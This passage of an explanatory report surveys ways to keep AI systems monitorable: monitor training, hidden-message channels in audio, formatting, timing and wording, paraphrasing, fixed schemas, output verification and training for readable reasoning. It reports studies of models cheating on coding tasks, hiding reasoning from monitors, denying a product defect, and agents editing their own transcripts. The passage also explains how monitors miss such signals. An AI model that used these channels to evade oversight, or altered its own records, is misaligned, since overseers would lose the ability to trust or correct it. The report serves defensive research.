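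Retraining reduced the problem. Before retraining, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of the answered harmful requests in indirect wording, in a set that Karne had kept out of training. After training on other harmful requests in all three styles, it caught 98%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three styles to the training data, it caught 89% and flagged only 1.1% of the harmless ones in indirect wording.

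The retrained monitor flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contained a violent word, such as a question about killing a computer process, up from 0.4% before retraining. Another version halved that rate but caught fewer harmful requests that were phrased persuasively.

These monitors read users' requests, not the model's replies. A harmful reply may be more explicit than the request that led to it, so the miss rates don't apply directly to output monitors. But the study does show that giving a monitor the whole text is not enough if it was trained to look for the wrong thing. GPT-5.4 did better on harmful images when its instructions named each harmful use, which supports the same conclusion.

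### Passing on only what the monitor checked

Instead of giving the monitor everything the recipient gets, a company can give the recipient only what the monitor has checked. The residue then never reaches anyone. If M is a hidden message, V the monitor's view and R what the recipient gets, and R depends only on V, the data-processing inequality gives

I(M; R) ≤ I(M; V)

The recipient no longer has any evidence about the message that the monitor lacks, but the monitor might still fail to understand what it reads.

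For a voice assistant, this means discarding the original audio and having a separate program read the approved transcript aloud. That removes any menacing tone, imitated voice or background gunfire. The program must receive only the approved words and use a fixed voice and style, because a model that could set the style would still control part of what the caller hears.

The caller also loses the assistant's expressiveness. A fixed voice can't sound gentle with a grieving caller and cheerful with a child, and it can't demonstrate how to pronounce a French vowel or hum a tune. Replies are also slower because the system has to produce and check the words before generating the speech. Separate checks on sound and words, as in AudioGuard, keep the original voice but cover only the sounds their developers chose to label.

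The company can convert written output to a standard format before passing it on. Software can merge repeated spaces, remove characters that don't display and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets. This destroys messages stored in those features without changing the wording. It can also damage useful content. In Python code, for instance, the spaces at the start of a line affect what the program does, and a name in Greek needs Greek letters.

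Standard timing works the same way. If a system holds each tool call until the next ten-second mark, small differences in delay disappear. The average wait is five seconds, which adds about 83 minutes to a run of 1,000 consecutive calls. An agent could still signal by choosing which mark to use, so closing the channel completely would require a fixed schedule with dummy calls in the empty slots.

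None of this works when the recipient needs the part the monitor can't see. For example, a person who asks for a picture can't use a caption instead.

### Rewriting the words

Paraphrasing can remove a message hidden in the choice of words, which standardizing the formatting doesn't do. The recipient has to get the paraphrase instead of the original, because paraphrasing only the monitor's copy would leave the hidden message intact. If the concern is hidden reasoning, the model has to continue from the paraphrase of its own text.

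Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives. In their tests, one program answered a question while hiding a random string of bits, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answer, and another program tried to recover the string. They used a weaker model than GPT-4, which did most of the hiding, so that the paraphraser would be less likely to notice the hidden content and preserve it. If the string has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a share f of cases, their estimate of the capacity is

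C = n − f × log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) × log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

If a six-bit string is recovered half the time, C is about 2 bits. This estimate can be too low because it counts every imperfect recovery as useless.

With suitable paraphrasing, even the best method the researchers built for hiding information carried no more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text on average. At that rate, a random 12-character password (79 bits) would need at least 26 kilobytes, or several thousand words. But a yes-or-no signal would need only about 330 characters, and a 40-kilobyte chain of thought could still hold 120 bits. For long reasoning, Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing at several points to stop a model from passing hidden information from one part to the next.

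Paraphrasing did little damage to reasoning about mathematics problems, but it lowered the quality of answers to open-ended questions by 8%, as judged by GPT-4. A paraphrase can keep the few essential steps of a mathematical argument, but much of the value of an essay or a poem may lie in its exact wording.

Later experiments show that models can adapt to paraphrasing. Dineen and colleagues let pairs of agents develop private signals and then paraphrased their final messages. The receiver's success rate fell from 98.8% to 45%. With every message paraphrased from the first exchange, the agents learned more slowly but still reached 75% to 87.5% success by round 60 in three games, compared with 100% without paraphrasing. A test that adds paraphrasing only at the end can therefore overstate how well paraphrasing works over time.

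Paraphrasing also fails to remove signals stored in a text's meaning. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) studied signals encoded in the kind of reasoning used at each step and found that ordinary paraphrasing largely preserved them. Rewriting that targeted the kind of reasoning cut the accuracy of the recovered messages by 58 to 72 percentage points, but some signal remained. To use this defense, an operator has to know or guess where the signal is.

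Heavier paraphrasing removes more hidden signals, but it can also change the facts. Anwar and colleagues compared two paraphrasers on their loan summaries. The one that disrupted more hidden signals also dropped details such as high expenses and negative cash flow, which made a model reading the summaries more likely to predict approval. This happened even with summaries that contained nothing hidden. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, one paraphrase described available logs as under active review. An operator who uses paraphrasing in consequential decisions therefore also has to check the paraphrases for errors.

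### Allowing fewer forms of output

A *fixed schema* requires the output to follow a set form, such as four fields with five permitted values each. Such a form can carry at most

4 × log₂(5) ≈ 9.3 bits

however carefully the sender chooses the values. Numbers need limits as well. A confidence score between 0 and 1 with four decimal places has 10,001 possible values and room for 13.3 bits, whereas a score rounded to the nearest tenth has 11 values and room for 3.5. The schema also has to fix the order of the fields, or the order becomes another choice.

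These are upper limits, and the ordinary content of an honest answer takes up much of the space. A fixed form also prevents the model from explaining an unusual case or mentioning a problem that the form doesn't anticipate. A free-text comment field solves that but lets the model hide information in its wording again. Even the strictest schema can't stop a model from choosing the wrong permitted value, such as "approve" for a fraudulent payment.

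Another approach, used in *DiFR*, keeps free text but recomputes each token with the same random seed to check that the stated model produced it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an attacker who controls a server and hides the model's weights (the numbers that define it) in replies to users.

The attacker can hide information only by changing tokens, and most changes produce a token that the honest computation would almost never have chosen. What remains available is the small amount of variation that rounding causes. For the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found that less than 0.5% of the traffic's information could carry stolen data without detection. That slows the attacker at least 200-fold:

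1 / 0.005 = 200

In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate for this result as 10⁻² in the abstract but 10⁻²% in the list of contributions. Over a million checks, the first would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100, so the practical burden of false alarms is unclear.

Checking a finished text is faster than writing it, because a model can process all its tokens in parallel, typically at three to ten times the speed of generation. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but Rinberg and colleagues estimate that these take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of the Llama 2 generation. Their own method requires a trusted copy of the model on a separate system, which outside customers of a closed model don't have.

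Output verification doesn't help with most of the concerns in earlier sections. It detects tampering with the server, substitution of a different model and software faults, but not a model's own misbehavior. If the model itself hides a message in its output, the tokens are exactly the ones it would produce, so they pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case.

### Training models to stay readable

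The remaining option is to change what the model writes, as the extra training in *Monitorability Is Trainable* does. To set the reward, Bakker and Anwar measured how much each chain of thought helped to predict the output that followed it. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × ln[ p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

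Here p(o | x, z) is the probability that the model assigns to output o after prompt x and chain of thought z. Suppose an output of one token has probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought made the output equally likely, the reward would be 0, because reading the output's own chain of thought would not help predict it.

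The training also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so that a model can't raise its average by improving those that are already clear. It penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages it from giving its words new private meanings.

The table shows how this training affected the three experimental models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

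| How the reasoning got worse | Model | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to shorten it | GPT-OSS-120B | Average score of 3.48 out of 4 on science questions, down from 3.79 | Recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length |
| Training to evade a monitor | Qwen2.5-7B | Cheated on 86% of programming tasks; monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating | Cheated on 27%; monitor caught 37% |
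| Training on documents about a monitor | GPT-OSS-120B | Denied a known product defect in 56% of cases; monitor caught 40% of the denials | Denied it in 25%; monitor caught 93% |

The results for shorter reasoning are modest in absolute terms. The loss was 0.31 points on a four-point scale for how complete and understandable the reasoning was, and the training recovered about 0.18 points. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss.

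The improvement for the cheating model was larger, mostly because the model cheated less. After the extra training, the share of its programs that were cheats the monitor missed fell from about 85% to about 17%. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. Without the penalty on changed outputs, balanced accuracy would also have been 67%, but the monitor would have falsely flagged 20% of honest programs instead of 4%.

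The researchers also trained a small DeepSeek model whose reasoning they had not damaged. After this training, two monitors that read part of the model's reasoning were 3 to 11 points more accurate at predicting whether its answer would be unsafe, across three safety test sets. In a separate test on ethical judgments, another model's chains of thought became about twice as long, so writing and reading them took more computing power.

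These were all controlled experiments on open models. Bakker and Anwar did not establish whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, or whether its benefits last through later training. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

Penalizing suspicious reasoning, the more obvious approach, can backfire: small models have learned substitutes for forbidden words. Rewarding a model when a monitor judges it correctly has brought only limited and inconsistent gains, according to earlier work that Bakker and Anwar cite. Models can learn concealment even when monitors are kept out of the reward. Bakker and Anwar cite Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that grading only a model's outputs can teach it to obscure its reasoning, even on unfamiliar tasks. The model in the last row of the table learned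 concealment from documents that only described a monitor and the threat of being shut down.

Further training can also remove a hidden code, sometimes by accident. In an experiment reported in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), researchers taught models to encode information in their text and then trained them on ordinary material. A decoder's accuracy per bit fell from 96% to 65% after about 1,500 examples, and to 50%, the level of guessing, after 7,000. If the errors are independent, a code read at 65% accuracy can carry less than a tenth of the information it carried originally. The researchers had implanted this code, however, and a habit that helps a model earn rewards might be harder to remove.

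### What the UK institute recommends

For its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofit organizations and universities. Taylor and colleagues concluded that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers act. They identified more than 20 ways in which this could happen and made four main recommendations:

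- Use a varied set of existing methods, including monitors of reasoning and actions, tests of behavior and probes.
- Measure the properties that oversight depends on, publish changes and forecast whether those properties will last.
- Keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, preserve reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs good enough to reproduce an incident.
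- Develop newer methods, such as training for honesty and better inspection of models' internal signals, in case current ones fail.

In Karne's results, seven monitors of different kinds shared a blind spot, so variety alone may help less than expected. Taylor and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, advising that the sources a developer keeps out of training should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones it trains on.

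The advice to keep fragile evidence out of training is in tension with *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which trains the chain of thought directly. Its reward doesn't come from a monitor, but a developer who used this method could no longer treat the chain of thought as evidence untouched by training. The developer would need other evidence, such as probes or records of actions, to check whether the reasoning had become more revealing or only looked that way. The experts in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such training would carry over from the training environment to real use, and about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm.

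UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes recommendations that developers are free to ignore. The institute says it wants to develop best practice with the industry, not impose requirements, and notes that the experts it interviewed don't necessarily endorse every recommendation. Preserving readable reasoning could mean giving up a design that makes a model more capable, which is hard for one company to do while its competitors don't. After news reports about GPT-6 Astra's design, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the reports were true, the design might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026).

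### Monitoring and accountability

The lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) give another reason to preserve readable evidence. In *Suspicious Minds*, they argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable if that makes them harder to scrutinize. They point to the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at other companies. In such incidents, the same command might have come from a misunderstanding, a planted instruction or a deliberate plan, and each calls for a different response.

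One objection is that the law could make a company pay for any harm its agent caused, even if no one knew why the agent acted. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Making companies pay for harm would also give them a financial reason to invest in monitoring. But payment comes after the harm, and someone still has to establish which agent caused it and how to prevent it from happening again.

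Another objection is that courts infer people's intent from conduct and documents, without reading their thoughts, and could do the same with an AI agent. But courts can also question a person. According to Henry, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts.

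Those transcripts also show that a readable record can be false, which is a further problem with the argument for readable reasoning. The evaluation organization METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. Accountability therefore also requires records that the agent can't edit, and ideally a preserved copy of the model. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep.

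Readable reasoning matters less where someone can check the result independently. A mathematical proof that passes a proof checker is correct, whatever reasoning the model wrote to reach it. Few of the tasks that companies give to agents can be checked that thoroughly.

### Matching remedies to losses

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider view for the monitor | Sound, images, reasoning or actions missing from the view | Evidence that the monitor receives but misjudges | Computing power, delay and privacy |
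| Monitor training on varied wording | Harm in indirect language | Anything missing from the view | False alarms on some harmless text |
| Second run with one thing changed | Use of private data that a single run can't reveal | Systems that recognize the test | Extra runs |
| Speech regenerated from checked text | Tone, voice and background sound | Harm in the words | Expressiveness and delay |
| Standard formatting and timing | Spacing, hidden characters and small delays | Wording and meaning | Useful layout and speed |
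| Paraphrasing | Messages in exact wording | Messages in the meaning or order of points | Detail and sometimes accuracy |
| Fixed schema | Most free choices of wording and layout | The choice among permitted answers | Explanation and flexibility |
| Output verification | Tampering with the server or the model | Anything the model itself would write | A trusted copy of the model and extra computing |
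| Training for monitorability | Relevant reasoning that the model leaves out | Reasoning that the model can do without text | Longer reasoning and possible changes in behavior |
| Protected logs and preserved models | Missing or altered evidence after an incident | The harm already done | Storage, security and privacy |
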